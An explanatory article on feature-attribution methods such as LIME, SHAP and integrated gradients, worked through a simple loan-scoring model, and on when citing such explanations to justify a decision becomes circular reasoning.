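# Circular reasoning in post-hoc explanations of machine-learning decisions

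## How feature attributions explain a decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. One common form is the feature attribution, which lists the facts that went into the decision and scores each by how much it moved the result. Researchers build such methods so that doctors, judges and loan officers can tell how far to trust a prediction, as Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). The reasoning becomes circular when someone cites the list as evidence that the decision is right, although the list only repeats the rule that produced the decision. To judge whether this has happened, one has to know how the scores were calculated.

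A model is a function f that turns an input into an output. Take a lender whose model reads three features of each applicant: yearly income in tens of thousands, years in the current job, and number of missed payments. The output is a score:

f(x) = 2 × income + 1 × years in job − 5 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more. The features, the weights 2, 1 and −5, and the threshold of 6 are the model's criteria. A learning algorithm usually sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs match a label, the recorded outcome in past cases, as closely as possible. For a lender, the label would be whether earlier borrowers repaid.

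The average applicant earns 40,000, has spent four years in the job and has missed one payment. That gives 8 + 4 − 5 = 7, so the lender approves the application. The applicant we will use as an example from here on earns 30,000, has spent two years in the job and has missed two payments. That gives 6 + 2 − 10 = −2, so the lender refuses.

The loan model has only three weights, so nobody needs a separate method to explain it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. Explanation methods exist for models with thousands or millions of weights, which no one can understand just by reading the weights. The loan model is still a useful example because the reader can check by hand what each method does to it.

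### Four ways to compute the scores

Occlusion is the plainest of them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output of an image classifier at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". As a formula, the score of feature i is

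φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

A lending model cannot run without an income value, so "without" has to mean replacing the feature with a stand-in value. Here the stand-in is the average applicant's value. Raising the applicant's income from 3 to the average of 4 moves the score from −2 to 0, so income gets −2 − 0 = −2. Setting years in job to 4 also gives a score of 0, so years in job gets −2 too. Setting missed payments to 1 gives a score of 3, so missed payments get −2 − 3 = −5. The explanation took four calls to the model.

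LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many features at once and fits a simple model to what happens. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It first rewrites the input as a string of ones and zeros, where one means that a feature is present and zero that it is absent. It then draws random variants z with some features switched off, runs the model on each, and records f(z). Variants close to the original count for more, through a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls away. Finally it looks for the linear function g that makes

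Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible, where z′ is the string of ones and zeros for z, with a limit on how many features g may use. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

Three loan features allow only eight such strings. If "off" again means the average value, the model returns 7 with every feature off. It returns 5 with only income on, 5 with only years on, and 2 with only missed payments on. Income and years together give 3, either one together with missed payments gives 0, and all three give −2. The function g = 7 − 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 5z₃ matches all eight outputs, so a linear fit with an intercept that is allowed to use all three features returns coefficients of −2 for income, −2 for years and −5 for missed payments.

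Ribeiro and colleagues train the explaining model g using f(z), the output of the lender's model, as the label. The fit does not use the repayment records that trained that model. Nearly all the computation goes into querying f. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation with 5,000 samples takes under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and that one for a large image network takes around ten minutes.

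SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a 1953 rule by Lloyd Shapley for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output to expect from the model when one knows only the features in a set S. The score of feature i averages what i adds to v, over every set S that lacks it:

φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

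Here d is the number of features, |S| is the size of the set, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the loan case, income can be added to four sets. Adding it to the empty set lowers the expected score from 7 to 5, adding it to years lowers the score from 5 to 3, adding it to missed payments lowers the score from 2 to 0, and adding it to both lowers the score from 0 to −2. The fractions for these sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Every change is −2, so the weighted average is also −2.

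For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the sum reduces to the feature's weight times its difference from its average, φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). If income and years in job tend to rise together, the expected output given one of them depends on how the other is filled in, and different versions of SHAP then give different scores. Exact computation also needs 2^d values of v, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Software therefore either samples the sets or fits a regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen to reproduce Shapley's rule.

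Integrated gradients works by calculus. The gradient of f is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, and one might take it as the score directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of why that fails. Suppose that a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input x′, walk in a straight line from x′ to x, and add up the gradients on the way:

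φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral. The baseline for images is typically a black picture, and for the loan it is the average applicant. The loan model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, with components 2, 1 and −5. The applicant differs from the average by −1, −2 and 1. Multiplying each difference by its gradient component gives attributions of −2, −2 and −5.

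| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Score | −2 | 7 | | −9 |

### Adding up to the output

The bottom row of the table illustrates a property that SHAP scores always have. They add up to the output minus a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − φ₀

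The baseline φ₀ is the model's average output. For a linear model, this equals the score of the average applicant, 7, so the attributions must sum to −2 − 7 = −9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley's rule satisfies both local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Integrated gradients has the same additive property relative to its own baseline input, but occlusion does not always have it. If a model multiplies two features that both equal 1, removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so the two scores sum to 2 even though the output was only 1.

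Additivity concerns only how the attributions sum, and it holds for any f. If a lender scored people by the last digit of their telephone number, the attributions would add up just as exactly.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the average applicant is replaced with one who has zero income, zero years and zero missed payments, the same four methods return 6, 2 and −10. Income now counts for the applicant instead of against them. Both lists are correct, because an income of 30,000 adds points compared with zero income and loses points compared with 40,000.

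All four methods agree on the loan once they share a baseline because the loan model is linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give a nonlinear example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley's rule splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. The researchers concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Attribution methods can also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

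### What the methods consult

All four procedures get their information from the model f. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP feed altered inputs to f and record the outputs, while integrated gradients differentiates f. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places the first three in a family of 26 methods that simulate the removal of features and record how the model responds. Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods, including all four of these, fit a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the misfit. They also prove that no such fit can be best in every neighbourhood, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

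The attributions therefore approximate f. None of the four formulas contains the label. Computing the average applicant can bring in data, but only about applicants' features, not about who repaid. Some related methods do use the label. Covert and colleagues list several, such as permutation tests, that measure how much the model's error against the label grows when a feature is removed. These are mostly tools for studying a model over a whole dataset, and a refused applicant would not normally receive an explanation of this kind.

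*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how the same families of methods are now applied to language models, where they score pieces of text instead of income and missed payments. The scores come from the same source in both cases.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping the two apart, because an explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the lender's letter gave a short employment history as the reason for the refusal. Many readers would find that sensible, but it would be unfaithful if missed payments had counted most against the applicant in the model's score. The paper's example is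 a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because legal consequences depend on it.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would perform better, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's computation. Sun treats this benefit as a separate quality, utility. To measure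 faithfulness, evaluators have to test the explanation against the model itself, for example by erasing the highest-scoring features. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the result to be a matter of degree, because any simplification leaves something out.

An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write for their own outputs, distinguishes a wrong prediction with a faithful explanation from a convincing explanation that misreports what drove the prediction. It also cites findings that people often find model-written explanations persuasive when the prediction is incorrect. In the loan example, the attributions −2, −2 and −5 are as faithful as attributions can be, and they would be just as faithful if the weight on missed payments were a typing error.

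### Three questions about the refusal

A reader may try to use these numbers to answer three different questions: what did the model use, what would change the result, and was the refusal right?

The attributions are informative about what the model used. Compared with the average applicant, this one lost five points on missed payments and two each on income and years in the job. But the attributions do not give the full set of criteria. Income and years in the job have equal attributions, although their weights are 2 and 1, because the applicant is further below average on years. The threshold of 6 does not appear because the methods explained only the score, not the step from score to refusal.

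It is harder to tell from the attributions what would change the result. The applicant needs eight more points. Missed payments have the largest attribution, but reducing them to the average of one would give a score of 3, and the lender would still refuse. With no missed payments, the score would be 8 and the lender would approve. Either an income of 70,000 or ten years in the job would also be enough for approval. Calculating these changes requires the weights and the threshold, which the three attributions alone do not provide.

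Whether the refusal was right depends on questions such as whether this applicant would have repaid, and whether a missed payment should count against an applicant as much as 25,000 less in income. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?" and address only the first. An attribution can still help someone with outside knowledge judge a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Readers can conclude that the classifier is untrustworthy because they know those words have nothing to do with religion, but the scores don't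 contain that knowledge. In the applicant's case, the equivalent knowledge would be how often people with two missed payments go on to repay, which calls to f cannot provide.

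## What makes an explanation circular

An argument is circular when one of its premises is the conclusion, perhaps reworded, or when nobody could have grounds for a premise without first having grounds for the conclusion. The older name for this is begging the question, from the Latin *petitio principii*. The name goes back to a form of debate that Aristotle described, in which one person defended a thesis and another tried to refute it by asking yes-or-no questions. The questioner was not allowed to ask the defender outright to concede the point at issue. Most philosophers now use the two terms to mean much the same thing.

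A circular argument is logically valid, since any statement follows from itself, but it is faulty because a claim that needs support cannot support itself. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* gives this validity as a reason why people find the fault hard to spot, as the argument looks sound at first.

Validity also makes circularity hard to define, because the premises of any valid argument together already contain its conclusion. Edwards (1998), in *Pathological Circularity*, accepts that all good arguments are weakly circular in this sense, but says an argument begs the question when it depends on an assumption that its audience cannot accept without further argument.

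### Opium and its dormitive virtue

An explanation can be circular even though it normally starts from an undisputed fact and so has nothing to prove. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015), who study how children judge explanations, call an explanation circular when it repeats the information in the question and adds nothing. The standard example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. The student answers that it has a dormitive virtue, "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy".

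Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the answer that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and Taylor sorts their objections in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*. If "dormitive virtue" is only a name for the fact that opium makes people sleep, the answer repeats the question. Joseph Glanvill made this objection in 1665 to the claim that fire burns because of its heat, which he called "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium, the answer is not circular, but the virtue is mysterious because nobody knows anything about it except the effect it is supposed to explain. Other critics object that the answer leaves out the causal detail, such as how morphine binds to receptors in the brain. Treating a name as an explanation is called the nominal fallacy, as when people explain a bird's nest-building by calling it instinct.

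The phrase "high risk" can make a lender's explanation circular. If a lender calls people high risk whenever they score below 6, giving "high risk" as the reason for a refusal only restates the refusal. If the phrase refers to some further quality in the applicant, the lender needs evidence of that quality other than the score. If it means that similar borrowers often default, repayment records could prove the claim wrong.

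Even the student's answer gives some information. Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causes, and he notes that the answer rules out at least one possibility, that opium is inert and merchants who know this secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. An applicant who is told "Your score was too low" likewise learns that a lost form did not cause the refusal. But this has no bearing on whether the lender should have refused.

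### The refusal, premise by premise

The applicant from the loan example scored −2 and needed 6. Someone who cites the model's criteria to defend the refusal is relying on an argument of five lines, although usually only some of them appear on the page:

1. The applicant has an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments.
2. The model refuses anyone with those features.
3. So the model refused the applicant.
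4. The lender ought to refuse anyone the model refuses.
5. So the refusal was right.

Lines 1 to 3 are a sound explanation of the output. A general rule and particular facts together entail the refusal, so anyone who knew both beforehand could have predicted it. The explanation also meets a causal standard that Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, takes from the philosopher James Woodward. Under this standard, the cited factors must be enough to produce the outcome, and some change in them must change it. Here, clearing the applicant's missed payments would change the outcome.

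Line 4 is the first to address whether the lender should have refused, with the claim that the model's refusals are the ones a lender ought to make. Lines 3 and 4 together entail the conclusion, so an applicant who accepts that the model refused but doubts that it was right to must doubt line 4. This alone doesn't make the argument circular, since the same is true of any valid argument with one undisputed premise. Line 4 begs the question because the person offering the explanation can support it only with the model's criteria, and the applicant disputes whether those criteria pick out the right people. If the lender defends line 4 by citing this refusal and others like it as correct decisions, the argument assumes its own conclusion.

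How bad this is depends on what the reader already knows. Sgaravatti defines circularity relative to a person's evidence. An argument is circular for someone who would need to be justified in believing the conclusion to be justified in believing the premises. An auditor who has seen how refused applicants repaid elsewhere may have good grounds for line 4, but the applicant has only the letter and so lacks those grounds.

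Probability theory gives a way to check this. Circular arguments share their structure with arguments that people widely accept, as Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, point out, so the fault must lie in the content. Their *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) measures how strong an argument is with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim H after one learns the evidence E:

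P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / ( P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H) )

Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, use the same approach to separate good circular reasoning from bad. For the loan, let H be the claim that the applicant would have defaulted, and let E be the attributions of −2, −2 and −5. For a reader who knows the features, the averages and the weights, the attributions follow by arithmetic whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are both 1, and the formula returns P(H). A reader who put the chance of default at 10% before seeing the list should still put it at 10%. A reader who did not know the weights learns something about the model, but needs a separate reason to think the weights predict repayment.

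### Restated outcomes and restated criteria

Lenders can fill in the first three lines in more or less detail. "We refused your application because your score was too low" is a restated outcome. It contains only the input and the decision, and an applicant who already knows that the lender decides by score learns nothing from it. "We take off five points for each missed payment; you missed two, your score came to −2, and we require 6" is a restated criterion. It gives all or part of the rule that the model applied, but no support for that rule.

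Both are harmless as descriptions of what happened, but either becomes circular when someone offers it as a reason to think the decision was right. The restated criterion is easier to mistake for a justification because it contains real information and the reader can check the arithmetic.

Restated outcomes and restated criteria also need different repairs. Adding the weights and the threshold turns a restated outcome into a restated criterion, which tells the applicant what to change. Adding more detail about the model does not justify the criterion. If the lender printed every weight and intermediate sum, the applicant could still ask why a missed payment should lower the score by five points, and the answer would have to come from outside the model. Attribution lists are incomplete restatements of the criterion, since they give each feature's effect but not the threshold. It is disputed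 whether every faithful explanation also restates the criterion without justifying it.

### Faults that resemble circularity

People call arguments circular rather freely. In *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, Hahn (2011) re-examined several accusations of circularity in psychological research to ask whether circularity was the actual problem. Explanations of models need the same care, because a bad explanation may have a fault other than circularity, and fixing that fault may not remove any circularity that is also present.

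The unfaithful letter gives a short employment history as the reason for the refusal. If it cites national figures showing that people with under three years in a job default more often, it isn't circular, because those figures support the refusal independently of the model. The true attributions are faithful, but offering them as proof that the refusal was right is circular.

An incomplete explanation is not necessarily circular. The attributions are incomplete, but a lender who offers them only to show which factors counted is not arguing in a circle. A lender who publishes the whole formula and concludes from it that the refusal was right is making a circular argument, even though the explanation is complete.

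Circularity is different from triviality, which depends on what the reader already knows. If applicants can see their score and the threshold, telling them that the score fell short is trivial, but it is not circular if they only asked for confirmation. An attribution showing that a model with a million weights relied mostly on the applicant's postcode would be news to almost everyone, including the lender. If the lender then cited the postcode's high attribution score to show that the decision was sound, the explanation would be circular but not trivial.

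Rationalization is a fault in how someone arrives at a reason. A loan officer who refuses an applicant out of dislike, then searches the file for a respectable reason and finds two missed payments, is rationalizing. The reason may still be good if the officer can show from the bank's records that people with two missed payments seldom repay. Suppose instead that a lender publishes its scoring rule in advance, follows it exactly and cites it as proof that each refusal was right. That defence is circular, even though nobody invented a reason afterwards. The "post-hoc" in "post-hoc explanation" refers only to when the explanation is produced, so it does not settle whether anyone is rationalizing.

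### Hard cases

Sometimes the event being explained is also the evidence for the explanation. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, which absorb light at those wavelengths, and the lines may be the only evidence that the elements are there. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and argued that they need not be circular. Anyone who asks why the lines occur already accepts that they do, so the explanation does not have to prove it, though it would be circular if someone used it for that purpose. The explanation can also be well supported, because physics may show that only those elements would produce those lines.

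Attributions are often self-evidencing. When a model is too complex to read, the evidence that missed payments counted most is a set of outputs collected with LIME or occlusion, and the refused applicant's score is one of them. The reader still learns something new from the explanation, namely that a similar applicant with three missed payments would probably score even lower. The explanation is not circular by the definition used here, as long as it is used to explain the output. Hempel's point applies to the loan in that the same sentences can be a good explanation and a bad argument, depending on what someone uses them to show.

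A rule with independent validation data is harder to classify. Suppose the lender approves everyone for a month, whatever their score, and waits to see who repays. Of 1,000 borrowers, 100 default. Sixty of those 100 had scored below 6, as had 90 of the 900 who repaid. The default rate for borrowers who scored below 6 is therefore 60 in 150, or 40%, compared with 10% for all borrowers. If the lender reports these figures with the rule, the explanation does more than restate the criterion, because it supports line 4 with evidence of what borrowers did. That evidence may not be enough, since three borrowers below the threshold repaid for every two who defaulted, and somebody has to decide whether a 40% chance of default justifies rejecting all of them.

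The trial works only because the lender recorded repayment separately from the model's verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates the problem of lacking such a separate record with the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who has never checked her petrol tank except by looking at the gauge. The gauge reads full, so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After repeating this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* argues that it would be irrational for a listener to be persuaded by such an argument. A lender does what Roxanne does if it tests the model against "risk grades" in its files that the model itself assigned, since the two would agree perfectly however bad the model was.

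Real outcomes can mislead too. Watson describes a neural network that researchers trained to help sort pneumonia patients by risk. It predicted deaths better than competing models, yet it rated patients with asthma as unlikely to die. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. Hospital records would have confirmed the network's rule, but a hospital that used the rule to decide who needed attention would have endangered these patients. Validation data supports line 4 only if the recorded outcome still holds once people start acting on the model.

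Good validation data does not explain a decision either. Watson imagines a highly accurate model that diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous. When Jack and his doctor ask why the model made this diagnosis, the software company replies that they should accept it because the model is very accurate. Jack now has some reason to believe the diagnosis but no idea what produced it. A circular explanation gives its reader an idea of what produced a decision but no reason to believe it.

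Two claims can also support each other. A lender might say that its model is reliable because it gives most weight to missed payments, which predict default, and that missed payments predict default because a reliable model gives them most weight. Without other evidence, each claim depends entirely on the other. The psychologist Lance Rips has proposed that whether an argument is circular may depend on whether it repeats an earlier claim, whether the repetition falls within the same line of justification, and whether the claim rests on information that both sides accept. If the lender added the month-long trial as evidence that the model is reliable, and figures from other lenders as evidence that missed payments predict default, the explanation would still repeat itself but would not count as circular, because each claim would have its own evidence.

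The loop itself adds very little justification, however. *Impairment Arguments, Interests, and Circularity* lists independent reasons for the conclusion as one of the usual grounds for calling a circular argument benign, but notes that in its own example, an argument from independent reasons would be a different argument. The lender's justification also comes almost entirely from the trial and the outside figures. A lender who became more confident in the model because of the missed payments, then more confident about missed payments because of the model, and so on, would be counting the same figures several times.

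### A formal condition from automated fact checking

Researchers on automated fact checking have turned non-circularity into a condition that software could test. Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, deal with systems that give a verdict on a claim and explain it in words. They treat one kind of explanation as a set of propositions P with a relation R that links one proposition to the next. Their example is the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years. The explanation runs from "daffodils are perennials" to "perennials live at least two years" to the claim. Such an explanation is non-circular if no chain of propositions

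p₁ → p₂ → … → pₖ, with p₁ = pₖ

exists in R. In other words, nobody who follows the arrows can return to where they started.

A richer kind of explanation consists of arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, linked by relations of support and attack. Kotonya and Toni call such an explanation dialectically non-circular if no chain of supports or attacks leads from an argument back to itself. They note that an argument that supports itself may have no grounding in evidence. They also propose a score that checks whether each argument directly supports or attacks itself. As described, the score would miss two arguments that support or attack each other. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often the definition or the score would find real circularity.

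The condition is too strict for arguments that merely agree. Kotonya and Toni discuss the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House. One argument against it is that the country is a republic and has no king. Another is that the White House is the official residence of the president. Because both arguments reach the same verdict, Kotonya and Toni count them as supporting each other and draw an arrow in each direction. The two arrows form a cycle, so the explanation fails the condition, although each argument has its own premise. The explanation would pass if one argument counted as supporting another only when its conclusion backs one of the other's premises.

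The condition is too lenient for the refused loan. Arrows run from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, and from lines 3 and 4 to line 5. No arrow leads back, so the argument passes. If the lender defends line 4 by saying that refusals like this one have been right, an evaluator can draw an arrow from line 5 to line 4, which completes a cycle. But most lenders will never state or defend line 4, so an evaluator who uses the condition has to write it in and ask what supports it. If nothing does, the diagram still contains no cycle, even though the explanation begs the question.

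## Reporting a model's criteria and justifying its decision

A faithful explanation of the loan refusal has to mention income, years in the job and missed payments, because the model used nothing else. This suggests an objection to the idea of a circular explanation. If an explanation is circular whenever it reports the model's criteria, every faithful explanation is circular, and a lender could avoid circularity only by giving reasons the model never used.

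Reporting a criterion is different from using it to justify a decision. A lender who writes "each missed payment lowers your score by five points" is describing the model, and the description is either accurate or inaccurate. If the lender adds "so we were right to refuse you," it is making an argument, and the applicant can ask what supports it. Only the argument can be circular, and only if the lender has no support for it beyond the criteria.

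The objection still raises a fair question about what descriptions are for, since few refused applicants are interested in the software itself. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explaining models aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. A description that cannot justify a decision can still help with that assessment by exposing a fault in the decision.

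### When a reported criterion is news

Zerilli imagines a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending and links Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing with high criminality. A prisoner who learned this would have enough to challenge the score in court. Zerilli also discusses a real classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, because the wolf photographs generally had snow and the husky photographs did not. In both cases, as with the message headers in the religion classifier, the reader already has a standard that the model fails to meet.

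A description can count against a decision much more easily than in its favour. The refused applicant probably guessed that the lender looks at income and missed payments, so a letter that names them is little evidence of whether the refusal was right. An applicant who suspected the lender of using race or religion would have some reason to feel reassured by a faithful list of criteria without them. But the list would remove only that suspicion, and would not show whether five points is too much to take off for a missed payment.

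Reporting a criterion can also help the applicant find a mistake in the file. Suppose the lender has mixed up two customers and this applicant never missed a payment. The correct score would then be 8, enough for approval. The applicant could spot the error at once from a letter that mentioned two missed payments, but not from one that said only that the score was too low.

Reporting a model's criteria can show an applicant that the lender broke the law without showing that the refusal was a mistake. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, among other grounds. If the model also took off one point for being unmarried, an unmarried applicant with the same record would score −3. Without that deduction the score would be −2, and the lender would still refuse.

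Absurd criteria are harder to judge, because what looks absurd depends on what the reader knows. Zerilli accepts that people sometimes learn a model's reason and still cannot tell whether it is sound. Background knowledge explained the pneumonia network's odd finding about asthma, but some strange correlations have no known explanation, and he thinks it would be rash to dismiss them all. If a lender's model gave points for the age of an applicant's car, most applicants could not say whether this was a coincidence or a good sign of how people manage money. Settling the matter would take evidence beyond the attribution, such as repayment records.

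### Asking for a justification instead

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by automated decisions have been asking for the wrong thing. They base this on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

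They argue that post-hoc explanations are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. In their example, LIME would give one applicant, Steve, different coefficients from another, Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. They add that the explanation is not a good normative reason either, because a technical procedure for approximating a model does not reliably track moral considerations.

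Only the second complaint would apply to the loan example. The loan model is already linear, so Steve and Stacey would get the same weights, and the first complaint would not arise. But even a perfectly accurate list of weights would not show that they are the right ones.

Babic and colleagues also deny that people need to understand a system to trust it. Doctors do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Their model for reviewing decisions is the American appeal court, where a judge typically asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. In the same way, they say, the designers of an algorithm should be ready to defend how it distributes expected benefits and harms, by justifying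 either the process or the results.

In one of their examples, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and later finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may still be justified if the White patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. Deciding whether the rule is justified requires facts about the patients and a moral judgement about what the hospital owes them.

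In the month-long loan trial, 60 of the 150 borrowers who scored below 6 defaulted, as did 40 of the other 850. Suppose that each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $1,000. Lending to the low scorers then loses $60,000 − $9,000 = $51,000, while lending to the others makes $81,000 − $40,000 = $41,000. This is a reason for the threshold that does not come from the model, but it reflects only the lender's interests. A full justification would also need a reason why it is acceptable to turn away 90 people who would have repaid.

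This does not mean that the lender can stop describing its model. Babic and colleagues describe an organ-allocation algorithm that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it. But patients would lose trust only after someone had reported the criterion, so the example is also a good argument for reporting criteria. In an earlier paper, *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Babic and Cohen called post-hoc explanations insincere. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nicholson Price identifies three resulting harms: people cannot tell what to change, they lose trust when applicants compare explanations, and nobody can check whether the real decision rule is racist or sexist. The third harm matters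 only if people need to know the real rule.

The comparison with appeal judges has a similar weakness. A lender could write an excellent justification for refusing people with two missed payments when its model was actually refusing them for their postcodes. The lender would then be justifying a decision it had not made. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, and so concede that the real cause of a decision sometimes matters. They also accept that decision-makers can produce false justifications, and that some might use them merely to placate people. They reply that a lender who has to state a justification at least gives others something to challenge.

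### Reasons in everyday terms

Zerilli is more hopeful about explanations. He thinks an explanation is often enough for assessing a decision if it is short and meaningful, typically because it describes the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and if it lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. He does not think that models literally have beliefs, but he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that such descriptions can make complicated behaviour easier to predict, as when someone predicts a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win.

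He argues partly from how people treat human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives the two or three considerations that mattered to most of its members, and residents argue about those. Nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains. If a machine does an official's job, he says, people should by default hold it to the same standard. He also doubts that full detail would help, since a complete mathematical account of a neural network would obscure what the affected person needs to understand.

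In this style, the lender's explanation might read: "We believe that people who have missed payments are likely to default, and we want to avoid defaults." The attribution of −5 is a number computed from the model, whereas this explanation states a belief about borrowers that can be tested against repayment records. The everyday wording therefore shows the reader what evidence to ask for, but it does not provide that evidence, and a careless reader could mistake the lender's belief for an established fact.

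By a "justifying explanation" Zerilli means one that purports to justify a decision, and he says that the decision must also be reasonable by the standards of its field. He claims that such an explanation is enough for someone who already knows those standards, such as a person familiar with prudent lending. An experienced banker might see that five points per missed payment is harsh, but most applicants could not. For them, an explanation can meet both of Zerilli's conditions and still give no grounds for accepting the refusal.

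Because Zerilli emphasizes prediction, he values even some explanations that misstate a model's criteria. Suppose a model scores prisoners by age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race, and an explanation wrongly lists race as one of the criteria. Zerilli calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable as long as it predicts the scores, because it reflects a real pattern in the data. The explanation might alert a court to discrimination, but it would be a poor basis for an appeal, because the prison service could truthfully reply that its model does not use race as an input.

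### Explanations that simplify the model

Scientists deliberately leave things out of their models, and philosophers of science widely agree that such idealized models can give real understanding, which comes in degrees. Newton's mechanics is less accurate than Einstein's, yet students who learn it come to understand why objects fall. Critics often object that a post-hoc explanation is a rationalization because the explaining model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different answers, but as a general rule this objection would also apply to much of science.

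On one account of this kind, an explanation gives information about causal patterns, and a person understands it if they can use that information. Suppose the lender's model took off five points for each of the first three missed payments and ten for each one after. A linear explanation fitted around our applicant, who missed two, would give a deduction of five points per missed payment. That figure would be wrong for someone who had missed six, but our applicant could use it to work out correctly how clearing one missed payment would change their score. The explanation would leave out the larger deduction, which does not affect them.

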